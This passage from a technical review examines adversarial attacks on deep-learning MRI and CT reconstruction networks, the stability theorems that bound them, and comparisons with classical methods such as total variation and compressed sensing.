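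I-RIM's advantage at 4× fits the results of *Are deep learning MR reconstruction models robust against adversarial attacks?*, by Xiao, Li and colleagues. That paper compared three MRI algorithms and found that a network with a physical model coped better with new lesions than purely data-driven ones. But I-RIM's advantage had almost gone at 8×. Cheng and colleagues also found that blobs chosen to make the U-Net fail made I-RIM fail 89 percent of the time. The table gives 10.6 percent, so the two figures presumably come from different settings or different definitions of a loss.

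To test whether undersampling had destroyed the blobs, the team checked whether each one still changed the undersampled image by more than a small tolerance. Over 99 percent did. The amount of surviving information was also only weakly correlated with the damage (−0.14). However, a blob can pass this check by leaving a faint trace, which might not be enough to recover it. The retraining results are better evidence that the information survived. A network that recovers nearly all the blobs must be getting their positions from the data, so the original network had failed to use information that was available.

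To retrain the network, the team attacked it as it learned, added the resulting blobs to the training images and weighted errors around them ten times as heavily as the ordinary training loss. Overall image quality barely changed, with the U-Net's PSNR at 4× falling from 31.85 to 31.78 decibels and its SSIM from 0.721 to 0.719. These scores don't show whether a network loses a blob in most slices or only rarely.

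The synthetic blobs were a poor substitute for real lesions, and retraining on them brought little benefit there. A radiologist marked cartilage damage, meniscal tears, bone marrow lesions and cysts in the fastMRI knees, and the team measured the error inside the marked boxes. At 4×, retraining on blobs slightly raised the U-Net's average error, from 0.0521 to 0.0528, and lowered I-RIM's from 0.0465 to 0.0457. Retraining I-RIM on the marked lesions themselves lowered its error further, to 0.0423, but also made it more likely to lose blobs (17.4 percent instead of 10.6).

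Calivá and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot lesions in small patches of the reconstructions. It missed 10.3 percent of the abnormal patches in the U-Net's 4× images and 9.8 percent after the U-Net was retrained on blobs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same classifier missed 13.9 percent in the fully sampled images, where the lesions are clearest, so its miss rate probably doesn't measure how well a network preserves lesions. All of this work used simulated single-coil data, whereas clinical scanners record with many coils.

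### Attacks on a diagnosed injury

Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, moved to multi-coil data and real injuries. They used fastMRI+, a set of annotations that marks abnormalities in the fastMRI scans with boxes, and searched for noise that would do the most damage inside a box:

$$\max_z \|S \odot (f(\mathcal{M}(k+z)) - X)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z_i\|_2 \le \eta\,\|k_i\|_2 \ \text{for every coil } i.$$

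Here $k$ is the complete k-space data, $z$ the added noise, $\mathcal{M}$ the undersampling, $X$ the image from complete data and $S$ a mask that is 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere. The limit applies to each coil separately, so the attack cannot concentrate all its noise in one coil with a weak signal. Ten rounds of gradient ascent were enough. The attacker can choose where the error appears but not what it looks like, because any difference from the true image inside the box counts.

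The team attacked a U-Net and E2E-VarNet (the end-to-end variational network), an unrolled network that also estimates the sensitivity of each coil. They retrained both because the published versions had been trained on the test scans, and shrank both to fit their computers. They cut E2E-VarNet from 12 rounds to 8 and halved the number of channels in each.

E2E-VarNet gave better images than the other network at every noise level, but both got worse at a similar rate as the noise grew. Morshuis and colleagues found this surprising because E2E-VarNet repeatedly compares its image with the data. The Deep MRI result makes it less surprising, since that network's output matched the altered measurements perfectly and was still badly wrong.

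A senior radiologist helped interpret the images. One patient had a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, which runs through the middle of the knee. At 8× acceleration and a noise level of 2 percent, the ligament looked thick and swollen in the U-Net's reconstruction, as in an acute injury, while in E2E-VarNet's it could have been mistaken for an old tear. In another patient the ligament had ruptured, and the attack made it look more uniform and better defined, so a reader might miss the rupture. When the team added the attack noise from the first example to complete data, the change was barely visible.

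Genzel and colleagues reported that attacks on the whole image left diagnostically important regions largely intact. Morshuis and colleagues ran both whole-image attacks and attacks aimed at the box around the injury, and the targeted attacks damaged the injury much more. A likely reason is that a whole-image attack maximises the total error across all pixels, so it puts its limited noise where that total grows fastest, and a ligament has few pixels to contribute. Gandikota and colleagues found that localised attacks also change the appearance of lesions in low-dose CT scans.

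### Disturbances that could happen in a hospital

Morshuis and colleagues limited the noise to 2.5 percent of each coil's signal and checked that this was similar in size to the thermal noise in the background of the scans. They argue that similar noise could plausibly occur in practice. But thermal noise is random, so it would have to line up with the network's weak direction by chance to have the same effect.

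Their rotation test is more convincing on this point. They turned the knee by up to 5 degrees, simulated the scan, reconstructed the image and turned it back. Because the angle is a single number, they could try every tenth of a degree instead of following a gradient. Rotation did less harm than noise, but in one U-Net example a turn of −4.9 degrees blurred the ligament enough to suggest a tear instead of a mild sprain, while the image from complete data hardly changed. Quality in that example fell over a fair range of angles, and patients do lie a few degrees askew.

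Part of this loss may come from the scan rather than the network. Rotating the knee also rotates its k-space, so a fixed sampling pattern measures different frequencies of the same anatomy. Reconstructing the rotated data with a classical method would have helped to separate the two causes, but Morshuis and colleagues did not do this. Their clinical readings are a few chosen examples, which show that an attack can suggest a wrong diagnosis but not how often it would.

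An attack can also change the sampling pattern. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) uses the gradient to choose 8 entries of the sampling mask and flip them between measured and skipped, as a worst case of mistaken sampling. The purpose is to train networks that rely less on one exact pattern. The flips are not presented as simulating any particular scanner fault.

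### A white line on request

In February 2026, Buğday, Saeys and Peck, in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, specified the false detail in advance. They took a network's normal reconstruction $f(y)$, drew a short white line in the middle of it, and used the result as a target image $t$. Then they searched for a change $\delta$ to the k-space data that would make the network produce the target:

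$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{\|m \odot (f(y+\delta) - t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (f(y+\delta) - f(y))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the line is and 0 elsewhere. The left-hand term is small when the line appears, and the right-hand term is small when the rest of the image stays the same. Each denominator is the number of pixels in its region, so both terms are averages. Without this averaging, the line's few pixels would have little effect compared with the many thousands of others. The attack doesn't need a fully sampled scan because it builds the target from the network's own output. An attacker could draw another shape just as easily.

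The limit $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no k-space value may change by more than $\epsilon = 0.000001$. The search starts from random noise within this limit and runs for 150 iterations. Each iteration uses only the sign of the gradient to move every value by 0.0000001 in the direction that lowers the loss, then trims any change that exceeds the limit. The algorithm keeps the best perturbation it finds. It changes only the real parts of the complex k-space values, which Buğday and colleagues found sufficient.

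They attacked published versions of U-Net and E2E-VarNet, trained on fastMRI. To check that the perturbation was invisible, they filled the missing frequencies with zeros and compared the resulting images from the clean and altered data. They then compared the network's outputs in the same way. The normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) measures the size of the change relative to the image. Each cell of this table gives the average NRMSE for the inputs, then for the outputs.

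| Network and scan | PSNR (dB) | NRMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 → 34.2 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 → 28.5 | 0.02 → 0.23 | 1.00 → 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 → 26.0 | 0.01 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 → 31.7 | 0.02 → 0.42 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 → 41.7 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.98 |

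All the inputs stayed above 50 decibels, and every output changed much more than its input. VarNet was far more robust than U-Net on brain scans. On multi-coil knee scans, VarNet did better on PSNR and SSIM, but U-Net did better on NRMSE.

The damage often went well beyond the line. In the successful attacks that Buğday and colleagues show, brain images gained what look like extra sulci, the grooves in the brain's surface, and the knee joint changed shape. These changes are more worrying than the line because they look like anatomy. However, the team marked the suspicious areas itself and doesn't report having a radiologist read the images. Multi-coil images seemed more vulnerable than single-coil ones, perhaps because the perturbation can spread over all the coils.

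### Why the quality scores missed it

The outputs in the table score worse than the inputs, but the team could calculate this only because it had a clean reconstruction to compare with each attacked one. A hospital has one set of data and doesn't know whether it is clean. Buğday and colleagues therefore tried a comparison that a hospital could make. For both clean and attacked scans, they reconstructed the same data with total variation and scored how well the result agreed with the network's image. If the agreement had been clearly worse for attacked scans, a simple threshold would have caught them.

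The two sets of scores overlapped almost completely, even though the attack made no attempt to manipulate them. The only partial exception was SSIM for U-Net on brain scans, which had an unusual cluster near 0.1, but the overlap there was still too large for a reliable test.

Adding a small false detail or erasing a small lesion barely lowers the PSNR. An otherwise perfect 320 by 320 image still scores about 41 decibels if a false line covers 30 of its pixels and is brighter than its surroundings by half the brightness range. Even on clean data, a total-variation image and a network's image differ by much more than such a line adds, because they treat noise and fine texture differently. That difference also varies from patient to patient, which hides the line's contribution.

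The same ambiguity affects the table. VarNet's brain images averaged 41.7 decibels after the attack, and either a neatly drawn line or a slight overall disturbance with no line would produce about that value.

### How small is a millionth?

A limit of 0.000001 is large relative to fastMRI's raw values. The k-space values in the single-coil knee data averaged about 0.0000001, so small that Ramzi, Ciuciu and Starck (2020), in *Benchmarking MRI Reconstruction Neural Networks on Large Public Datasets*, had to multiply the data by a million before their networks would train properly. The attack could therefore change each value by ten times the average.

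The zero-filled input images still look the same because signal strength varies so much across k-space. A few low frequencies at the centre hold most of the signal. *MRBench* (Xu, Gatidis and Küstner, 2026) reports a largest input value of 0.00437 in multi-coil brain data, over 4,000 times the attack's limit. The high frequencies, which carry edges and fine detail, are much fainter, and the perturbation may be stronger than the signal in many of them.

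The final loss has a similar problem. Buğday and colleagues report that it was almost always around $10^{-8}$ or less, which they take as a sign of success. But the loss is in squared units of image brightness, and 99 percent of the image values in Xu and colleagues' brain data lie below 0.00017. If the outputs are on the same scale, an attack that failed to draw any of a line of that brightness on a dark background would have a loss of only about $0.00017^2$, or $3 \times 10^{-8}$. A loss of $10^{-8}$ could mean that more than half the line's brightness was missing.

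The table supports this doubt. U-Net's brain images changed by an average of 76 percent of their own size, although half of the loss is meant to keep everything outside the line unchanged. A loss that stays "negligibly small" through that much distortion cannot confirm that the line appeared. The paper doesn't report the loss before the attack, which would have resolved this question, or how often the line was visible. The printed pseudocode also clips the real parts of the data to between 0 and 1. This would set every negative value to 0 and visibly change the input, so the code that produced the table probably works differently.

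The results therefore support the claim that these networks magnify small, well-chosen changes to the data, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker can insert any detail. A straight white line is also very different from a lesion, which may have low contrast and soft edges and has to fit the anatomy around it. Buğday and colleagues suggest copying real abnormalities from annotated scans, such as a meniscal tear copied onto a healthy knee. That would be a much better test, particularly if radiologists read the results without knowing which scans had been attacked.

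They also conclude that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, but they found their perturbations through a directed search. Xu and colleagues tested random noise on cardiac scans, using three recent foundation models, which are networks trained on large and varied collections to handle many kinds of scan. Relative to the signal, their strongest noise was more than twice the limit that Morshuis and colleagues set, and image quality declined gradually. The models and the anatomy differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that random noise of this size rarely matches the perturbation that would harm a network most. Xu and colleagues did not search for that perturbation. None of the attacks described here targeted a diffusion model.

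## Why accurate reconstruction can be unstable

Retraining recovered most of the blobs that Cheng and colleagues' networks had lost, but Gottschling and colleagues argue that better training can't fix everything, because some of the instability follows from the scan itself. Their theorems cover any method that turns measurements into an image, including those without a neural network. They posted the first version of their argument in January 2020, and the mathematics journal *SIAM Review* published the final version in February 2025.

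### A lower limit on magnification

Take two images $f$ and $f'$, and suppose that a method $G$ recovers both from clean data with an error of at most $t$:

$$\|G(Af) - f\| \le t, \qquad \|G(Af') - f'\| \le t.$$

One way to get from $f$ to $f'$ is to go from $f$ to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of $f'$, and finally to $f'$ itself. The direct distance is never longer than this detour, so

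$$\|f - f'\| \le t + \|G(Af) - G(Af')\| + t.$$

The two reconstructions are therefore at least $\|f - f'\| - 2t$ apart, while the measurements that produced them are only $\|Af - Af'\|$ apart. Dividing one by the other gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, the worst magnification that the method can produce:

$$L \ge \frac{\|f - f'\| - 2t}{\|Af - Af'\|}.$$

This is the core of Theorem 4.5 in the paper's December 2023 revision.

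For example, suppose a scanner takes a single reading, $a + 0.01b$, of a two-pixel image $(a, b)$. The image (1, 0) gives a reading of 1, and (1, 1) gives 1.01. The images are 1 apart, but the readings differ by only 0.01. If a network is accurate to 0.05 on both images, its $L$ is at least $(1 - 0.1)/0.01 = 90$. When the true image is (1, 0) and an error of 0.01 raises the reading to 1.01, the output moves by at least 0.9, and the right-hand pixel appears bright although it is dark in the true image.

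The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so more layers, more training data or a different architecture cannot lower the 90 while the network stays accurate on both images.

Unlike exact inversion in the ill-conditioned two-beam scan, a simple formula called the pseudo-inverse is stable here. It returns the smallest image that fits the reading, about (1, 0.01) for a reading of 1 and (1.01, 0.01) for 1.01, but it never recovers the right-hand pixel. Instability arises when a method tries to fill in what the scanner barely measured. Single-coil MRI is similar, since the scanner records some frequencies at full strength and skips the rest.

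If the two sets of measurements are identical, no method can recover both images. The best compromise is an image halfway between them, which differs from each by half the distance between the two. That is why, as *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) notes, half the "worst-case kernel size" is a sharp lower bound on any method's worst error. Wu and colleagues recall that early critics of CT already worried about ghosts, structures that fit a finite number of projections but do not exist. Engineers dealt with them by adding assumptions about the image.

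$L$ describes the worst case, so the factor of 90 need not apply to every small error. A network's output could stay the same for errors of up to 0.004 in the reading and then change abruptly. Damage is guaranteed only for an error as large as the gap between the two sets of measurements. If noise and attacks always stay well below that gap, a network can be accurate on both images and still be safe.

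### False details from clean data

A method with a small $L$ avoids this instability but makes a different mistake. Let $f' = f + d$, where $d$ is a detail such as a lesion, and suppose that the method recovers $f'$ to within $t$. Then its output for the patient without the lesion satisfies

$$\|G(Af) - (f + d)\| \le L\,\|Ad\| + t.$$

If the lesion barely affects the measurements and $L$ is modest, the right-hand side is small, so the method draws the lesion in a patient who doesn't have it. In the two-pixel example, a method with $L = 10$ that recovers (1, 1) to within 0.05 must reconstruct the reading 1 as an image within 0.15 of (1, 1). Even without noise or an attacker, the right-hand pixel comes out at 0.85 or more when its true value is 0.

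Gottschling and colleagues say that such a method "overperforms", meaning that it recovers an image better than the data justify. A method that overperforms on one image can wrongly transfer its details to another, and one that does so on two or more images can hallucinate or be unstable. Methods can miss lesions for the same reason, since a stable method that recovers (1, 0) accurately has to lose the bright second pixel of (1, 1).

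Four simple methods applied to the two-pixel scan show the choices:

| Method | Output when the truth is (1, 0) | Output when the truth is (1, 1) | Largest magnification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the reading with the smallest sum of absolute values | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) | 1 |
| Fit the reading with the least total variation | (0.99, 0.99) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Return the same image every time | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
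| Recover both images exactly | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | at least 100 |

The top two methods are small versions of compressed sensing. Both are stable, but each fails badly on one of the images. Total variation recovers (1, 1) perfectly but adds a false bright pixel when the true image is (1, 0), so the theorem applies to classical methods too.

Comparing the output with the measurements would not reveal the false pixel, because (0.99, 0.99) gives a reading of 1, the recorded value. Gottschling and colleagues explain that data consistency alone doesn't help because a method can add anything from the null space to an image without changing its fit to the measurements. Deep MRI's damaged heart images were an example.

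### The price of extra accuracy

Rearranging the bound gives the smallest error that a method with a given $L$ can achieve on both images:

$$t \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|f - f'\| - L\,\|Af - Af'\|\right).$$

For the two-pixel scan, capping $L$ means accepting an error of at least $0.5 - 0.005L$ on one of the images. This minimum is 0.45 with a cap of 10, 0.25 with a cap of 50, and 0.05 with a cap of 90.

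Whether a larger $L$ helps depends on the noise. Suppose a method always sets the left-hand pixel to 1 and raises the right-hand pixel steadily as the reading goes from 1 to 1.01, with slope $L$ and the smallest error the bound allows. If noise can shift the reading by up to $\delta$, where $\delta$ is at most 0.01, the worst total error is $0.5 - 0.005L + L\delta$.

| Noise limit | Worst error with $L = 10$ | Worst error with $L = 90$ |
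|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The break-even noise level is 0.005, half the gap between the two clean readings. The sensitive method is clearly better when there is less noise than this. When there is more, the method is more accurate on clean data than its data warrant, and the extra accuracy only leads to larger errors on noisy data.

Ordinary training on noiseless measurements does not account for this break-even point. If the training set contains both (1, 0) and (1, 1), the error on both can reach zero only if $L$ is at least 100. Gottschling and colleagues warn that standard training may encourage hallucinations and instabilities, which fits Genzel and colleagues' objection to training on noiseless measurements.

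Training on noisy data changes which network is optimal. Suppose the two images are equally common and each reading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network with the lowest mean squared error would then set the right-hand pixel to 0.38 for a reading of 1 and to 0.62 for 1.01. Its $L$ would be about 25 instead of 100 or more, but it would no longer recover either image well.

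Real scans involve thousands of such compromises at once. According to Gottschling and colleagues, the trade-off is generally difficult to optimise, and for certain problems it may be impossible to construct an optimal method. In some cases, a stable and accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute it.

A similar trade-off applies to scans with no null space, if they are ill-conditioned. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, studied problems with at least as many measurements as unknowns. They write $\eta$ for a method's worst error on clean data. They call the method stable for errors up to size $\epsilon$ if there is a constant $C$ below 1 such that the total error never exceeds $\eta + C\|e\|$ for any measurement error $e$ within that size. The largest such $\epsilon$ is the stability radius $\rho$. If $\sigma$,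 the smallest singular value of $A$, is below 1, then

$$\rho \le \frac{2\eta\,\sigma}{1 - \sigma}.$$

The proof again compares two images. The second is the first moved a long way in the direction that $A$ shrinks most, which hardly changes the data. A method that reconstructs both images accurately therefore has to turn a small difference in the data into a large difference between the reconstructions.

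For the two-beam scan, $\sigma$ is about 0.005. A method with a worst clean error of 0.05 therefore has a stability radius of at most 0.0005. Allowing ten times that error, 0.5, raises the limit tenfold to 0.005.

This simple formula assumes that the method must recover every possible combination of pixel values, including pure static, which is much more than a radiologist needs. Evangelista and colleagues also prove a more general version for a restricted set of images, where the limit depends on which images are in the set. Their experiments used image deblurring rather than medical scans. One of their remedies deliberately gives up some accuracy by training the network to reproduce the output of a classical regularised method instead of the true image.

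### Harmful regions and random noise

An attack finds one harmful perturbation, but if the reconstruction method is continuous, nearby perturbations are harmful too. For example, the two-pixel network with $L = 90$ sets the right-hand pixel to at least 0.95 for a reading of 1.01. For readings between 1.009 and 1.011, that pixel can fall by at most 0.09, so it stays at 0.86 or above. If the true image is (1, 0), every reading in that interval gives a false bright pixel.

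With thousands of measurements, the interval becomes a ball in a space of thousands of dimensions, and Gottschling and colleagues prove that the damage extends over whole balls. Gaussian noise has some chance of landing in any ball, however small, so random noise has a nonzero probability of causing harmful errors (Theorems 4.6 and 4.7). Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems give no information about the variance of the noise. The noise might have to be far stronger than in a real scanner before the probability is large enough to matter.

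The volume of the ball in the proof can make this probability look far too small, because the harmful region can be much larger than the ball. In 1,000 dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by about $10^{301}$, which would suggest that random noise never does any harm. For example, though, a network might draw a false detail $d$ whenever the noise has a large enough component in the direction of $Ad$, whatever happens in the other directions. If each of 10,000 measurements has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the total noise has a size of about $100s$, but its component in any one fixed direction has a standard deviation of only $s$.

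If the detail changes the clean measurements by $2s$ in total, random noise matches or exceeds that change 2.3 percent of the time. An attacker could produce the same false detail with a perturbation 50 times smaller than the ordinary noise. If the detail changes the measurements by $5s$, the chance that ordinary noise causes this particular error drops below one in three million, but an attack would still work.

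So random noise is mainly a danger for details that it nearly hides. At a difference of $2s$, even the best possible test would confuse two equally common images 16 percent of the time. A poorly trained network could do worse, and many false details are possible, each with its own chance of appearing.

Gottschling and colleagues also tried random noise in practice. Of 100 random noise vectors, one produced a false dark area in the reconstruction. This is better evidence about errors that arise by accident than Antun and colleagues' noise experiment, because it didn't start from the result of an attack. Still, one case in 100 is too little to estimate the rate precisely. A true rate anywhere between about 0.03 and 5 percent is compatible with this result, and another network, scan or noise level could have a very different rate. A busy hospital would see false details every day at the upper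 end of that range, but only in one of every several thousand scans at the lower end.

### Kernel awareness

"Kernel" is another name for the null space. A method has kernel awareness if it takes account of which image differences the scan cannot or can hardly measure, and doesn't try to recover them. Ordinary training doesn't require this, since it rewards a network for matching the target images whether or not the measurements contain enough information to tell those images apart.

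Compressed sensing gets its kernel awareness from sparsity. If $A$ changes the squared length of the difference between two sparse images by no more than a fifth, as in Candes, Romberg and Tao's guarantee, then $\|Af - Af'\|$ is at least $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, times $\|f - f'\|$. Even with perfect recovery ($t = 0$), the lower limit on $L$ is then at most 1.12. The theorem still holds, but it no longer forces instability, because sparse images that differ substantially cannot have nearly the same data. Wu and colleagues put a compressed-sensing step into ACID for this reason, citing the 2020 version of Gottschling and colleagues' paper for the view that sparse regularisation has "at its heart a notion of kernel awareness".

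The method gains this protection by excluding some images in advance. If a patient's true image doesn't resemble the images the method treats as plausible, its reconstruction can be stable but wrong, like that of the method in the table above that turned (1, 1) into (1.01, 0).

Neural networks can satisfy a similar condition. *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia* (2025) analyses a method that fits a network to the measurements of the one image being reconstructed, without a collection of earlier scans. The analysis assumes restricted injectivity, which means that near the true image, the network's possible images vary only in certain directions, and $A$ must not shrink any of those directions to zero. Under this condition a large null space does no harm, but the error bound gets worse as $A$'s smallest stretching factor along those directions falls.

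A more expressive network can get closer to the true image. But its images also vary in more directions, so some of these are likely to lie close to the null space. Choosing the size of the network's range therefore involves a trade-off between accuracy and stability.

### Does this happen with real anatomy?

The argument implies that a network must be unstable only if two different images have nearly the same measurements and the network recovers both accurately. This matters for patients only if both images are also plausible. It is easy to find two images with identical measurements, because adding a pattern made entirely of skipped frequencies to any MRI image leaves its measurements unchanged. But most such patterns look nothing like anatomy, so there is no reason to expect a network to recover the resulting image accurately. If it doesn't, the bound does not apply.

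Recovering a small lesion may not require a large $L$. A single bright pixel has the same strength at every spatial frequency, so a single-coil scan of one third of k-space records exactly one third of its energy, whichever frequencies it samples. The difference in the data is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, times the difference in the image, so even perfect recovery of the pixel requires an $L$ of only about 1.7, or 2.8 at eightfold acceleration. A compact blob of several pixels lies even further from the null space, because more of its energy is in the low frequencies, which scanners usually sample densely.

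The null space therefore probably isn't the main reason Cheng and colleagues' networks lost so many blobs, which is consistent with the fact that retraining them worked.

A badly designed scan can completely miss other plausible differences. If a single-coil scanner samples only every second row of k-space, moving a lesion by half the height of the image leaves all the measurements unchanged. Real protocols avoid this by sampling the centre of k-space fully, spacing the gaps irregularly or using several coils. The number of dangerous pairs of images that remain depends on the sampling pattern and the anatomy, and the theorem does not give that number.

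A network may also fail to recover one of the two images because it is rare. In the two-pixel scan with Gaussian noise of 0.01, only one training patient in 100 might look like (1, 1). For a reading of 1.01, the network with the lowest mean squared error would then set the right-hand pixel to 0.016. This network is very stable, but it almost completely erases the rare bright pixel. The bound doesn't apply to it, yet it could erase a patient's rare lesion in the same way.

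The argument explains some of the attacks in the previous sections better than others. Morshuis and colleagues made a mildly sprained ligament look acutely injured. Both conditions occur in real patients, so the network may have been sensitive because it had learned to recover both. Confirming this would require finding real knees with each condition whose undersampled data are nearly the same. Deep MRI's worst heart image was almost unrecognisable. No patient's heart looks like that, so the need to recover some other heart accurately can't explain why the network produced it.

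The bound is a lower limit, so a trained network can be much more unstable than its accuracy requires. A two-pixel network could be accurate to 0.05 and have an $L$ of 1,000 instead of the minimum of 90. Better training could then remove most of the instability without reducing accuracy. Only lowering $L$ below 90 would require giving up some accuracy. A successful attack shows that a network is unstable, but not how much of the instability is avoidable.

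To separate the two, researchers would need to search for realistic pairs of images with nearly the same data, check that the network recovers both, and compare the resulting limit with the magnification that an attack finds. A follow-up paper, *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025), makes progress on a related question. It develops computable bounds on how accurate any method can be for a given problem, using an average instead of only the worst pair of images. Engineers could use such a bound to identify sampling patterns that leave too much undetermined before they train a network. The bound would be only as reliable as the collection of images used to compute it, and rare abnormalities would have little weight in an average.

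## Whether classical methods resist attacks better

Hybrid methods such as ACID use compressed sensing to stabilise a neural network, which makes most sense if compressed sensing is the more stable of the two. Antun and colleagues concluded that it is, but they never searched for perturbations that would damage compressed sensing's reconstructions. Several teams have since attacked classical methods directly. In MRI, they mostly found that networks resist attacks about as well as classical methods do. In CT, a 2023 study found that classical methods resist attacks much better, at least when the attack targets the whole image.

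### Attacking an iterative solver

To attack a method efficiently, an attacker needs the gradient, which describes how the reconstruction responds to a small change in each measurement. A network is a fixed chain of simple operations, so backpropagation can compute the gradient. Total-variation (TV) minimisation has no such fixed formula, because its output is whichever image minimises a function, and a solver finds that image by repeated correction.

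An attacker could estimate a gradient by changing one measurement slightly at a time and reconstructing the image after each change. For a simulated MRI scan with 10,941 complex measurements, each gradient would take almost 22,000 reconstructions, and an attack needs many gradients.

Genzel and colleagues unrolled the solver instead, treating its steps as the layers of a very deep network without trained weights. The wavelet algorithm from the first section shows how this works. If $J_t$ describes how the image $x_t$ depends on the data, one round of the algorithm gives

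$$J_{t+1} = \Phi^H D_t \Phi\left[(I - \alpha A^H A)J_t + \alpha A^H\right].$$

The bracket comes from the physics step, and $D_t$ comes from the soft thresholding. For real coefficients, $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. An entry is one if the coefficient is above the threshold, so a small change to it passes through in full, and zero if the threshold has set the coefficient to zero, so a small change to it has no effect.

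Backpropagation has to store every intermediate image, so thousands of steps take too much memory. For simulated MRI scans, Genzel and colleagues used 2,000 solver steps for a full reconstruction but only 200 for each gradient, starting from precomputed values. The resulting gradient is approximate because $J$ approaches its correct value gradually. With one pixel, measured directly, a step size of 0.5 and no thresholding, $J$ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 on its way to 1. A good starting image doesn't help, because $J$ still starts at zero. In this algorithm, $J$ also grows most slowly along the directions that $A$ barely measures, which are the most useful ones for an attacker.

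They also ran the attack search for fewer rounds on TV than on the networks, with 250 rounds instead of 1,000 for simulated MRI and 15 instead of 500 for CT. Both shortcuts probably weakened the attacks on TV, so TV may look more robust in their results than it is.

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, by Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, avoids unrolling. It searches for the image $x$ and the perturbation $z$ together:

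$$\min_{x,\;\|z\|_2 \le \epsilon\|Ax^*\|_2}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|Ax - (Ax^* + z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|Hx\|_1 - \beta\|x - x^*\|_2^2.$$

Here $x^*$ is the true image and $H$ is a wavelet transform. The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction problem for the altered data, and the last term favours an $x$ far from $x^*$. For a fixed $x$, the best $z$ is $A(x - x^*)$, trimmed to the size limit. The attack therefore searches for a sparse, wrong image that would produce nearly the same data as the true one. The team then ran the normal solver on the altered data, because only that result shows whether the attack worked. This method is simple, but it doesn't directly maximise the solver's error, so it may miss the worst perturbation.

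### Giving each method its own attack

Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks and compared them with TV, using over two years of GPU time. Their U-Net and Tiramisu (a more densely connected relative) clean up a rough image. In some versions, a trained layer also replaces the formula that produces the rough image. ItNet is an unrolled network with eight rounds. In the simulated tests, TV had an advantage because its regularisation strength was tuned to each noise level. A hospital could not tune it this way because it doesn't know how strong an attack is.

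The table gives the average error as a percentage of the image's size, first on clean data and then under the strongest attack. The team set this attack in each test at the level where TV's images became unacceptable.

| Test | Attack size | TV | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D signals with flat steps, 100 measurements of 256 values | 6% | 0.0 → 17.2 | 2.5 → 18.3 | 0.5 → 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 300 measurements of 784 pixels | 10% | 15.3 → 50.9 | 9.8 → 25.1 | 2.5 → 18.1 |
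| Ellipse phantoms, 17% of k-space | 8% | 0.4 → 20.7 | 2.9 → 20.4 | 1.5 → 19.0 |
| fastMRI knees, 17% of k-space | 2.5% | 8.4 → 13.0 | 8.2 → 9.8 | 7.1 → 9.2 |

The claim that networks are "at least as robust" is true of the best network in each test, but not of every network. On the 1D signals, the U-Net did slightly worse than TV at every noise level. TV also did better under very small attacks on images made of flat patches, which suit it. With a 0.5 percent attack on the ellipses, its error was 2.5 percent, against 2.8 for ItNet and 4.3 for the U-Net. On real knee images, which are not made of flat patches, TV's error grew by 4.6 percentage points and the U-Net's by 1.7.

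Random noise of the same size did far less harm. On the ellipses, 8 percent noise left errors of 5.5 percent for TV and 2.5 percent for ItNet. Genzel and colleagues call the gap between random noise and attacks comparable for both kinds of method. The gap is similar in percentage points, about 15 for TV and 16 for ItNet, but the attack was four times as harmful as random noise for TV and almost eight times as harmful for ItNet. An engineer who tested only with random noise would overestimate ItNet's safety margin more than TV's.

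The damage also looked different. TV's images lost resolution and broke into flat terraces with point-like specks. The networks' images stayed sharp, but the strongest attacks added false ellipses. The same ellipses appeared when TV reconstructed images from the data perturbed to attack ItNet, so the attack had put them into the data and they were not just artefacts of ItNet. The perturbations made for TV did not harm the networks. Even if the total errors are similar, the networks' failures are arguably more dangerous, because a reader can see that a terraced image is poor but has no reason to doubt a sharp ellipse.

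Stable reconstruction doesn't protect software that reads the image afterwards. Genzel and colleagues connected each reconstruction method to a network that recognises handwritten digits and attacked the whole chain. The reconstructed digits stayed legible to a person, but beyond a certain noise level the classifier got almost all of them wrong, whether total variation or a network had made the image.

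These average errors all come from simulated single-coil MRI or abstract measurements. Darestani and colleagues used real 15-coil knee data at fourfold acceleration and attacked four methods on 10 images each: a U-Net, the unrolled E2E-VarNet, wavelet-based compressed sensing, and ConvDecoder, an untrained network. An untrained network needs no earlier scans, because it starts with random weights and the algorithm adjusts them until the network's output fits the one scan being reconstructed.

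Each of the four methods was vulnerable to perturbations made for it, of up to 8 percent of the k-space signal. Perturbations made for the U-Net had little effect on compressed sensing, as Antun and colleagues had found, but perturbations made for compressed sensing also had little effect on the U-Net. The earlier experiment could therefore be correct and still support the wrong conclusion. Replacing the wavelets with another sparse representation made little difference.

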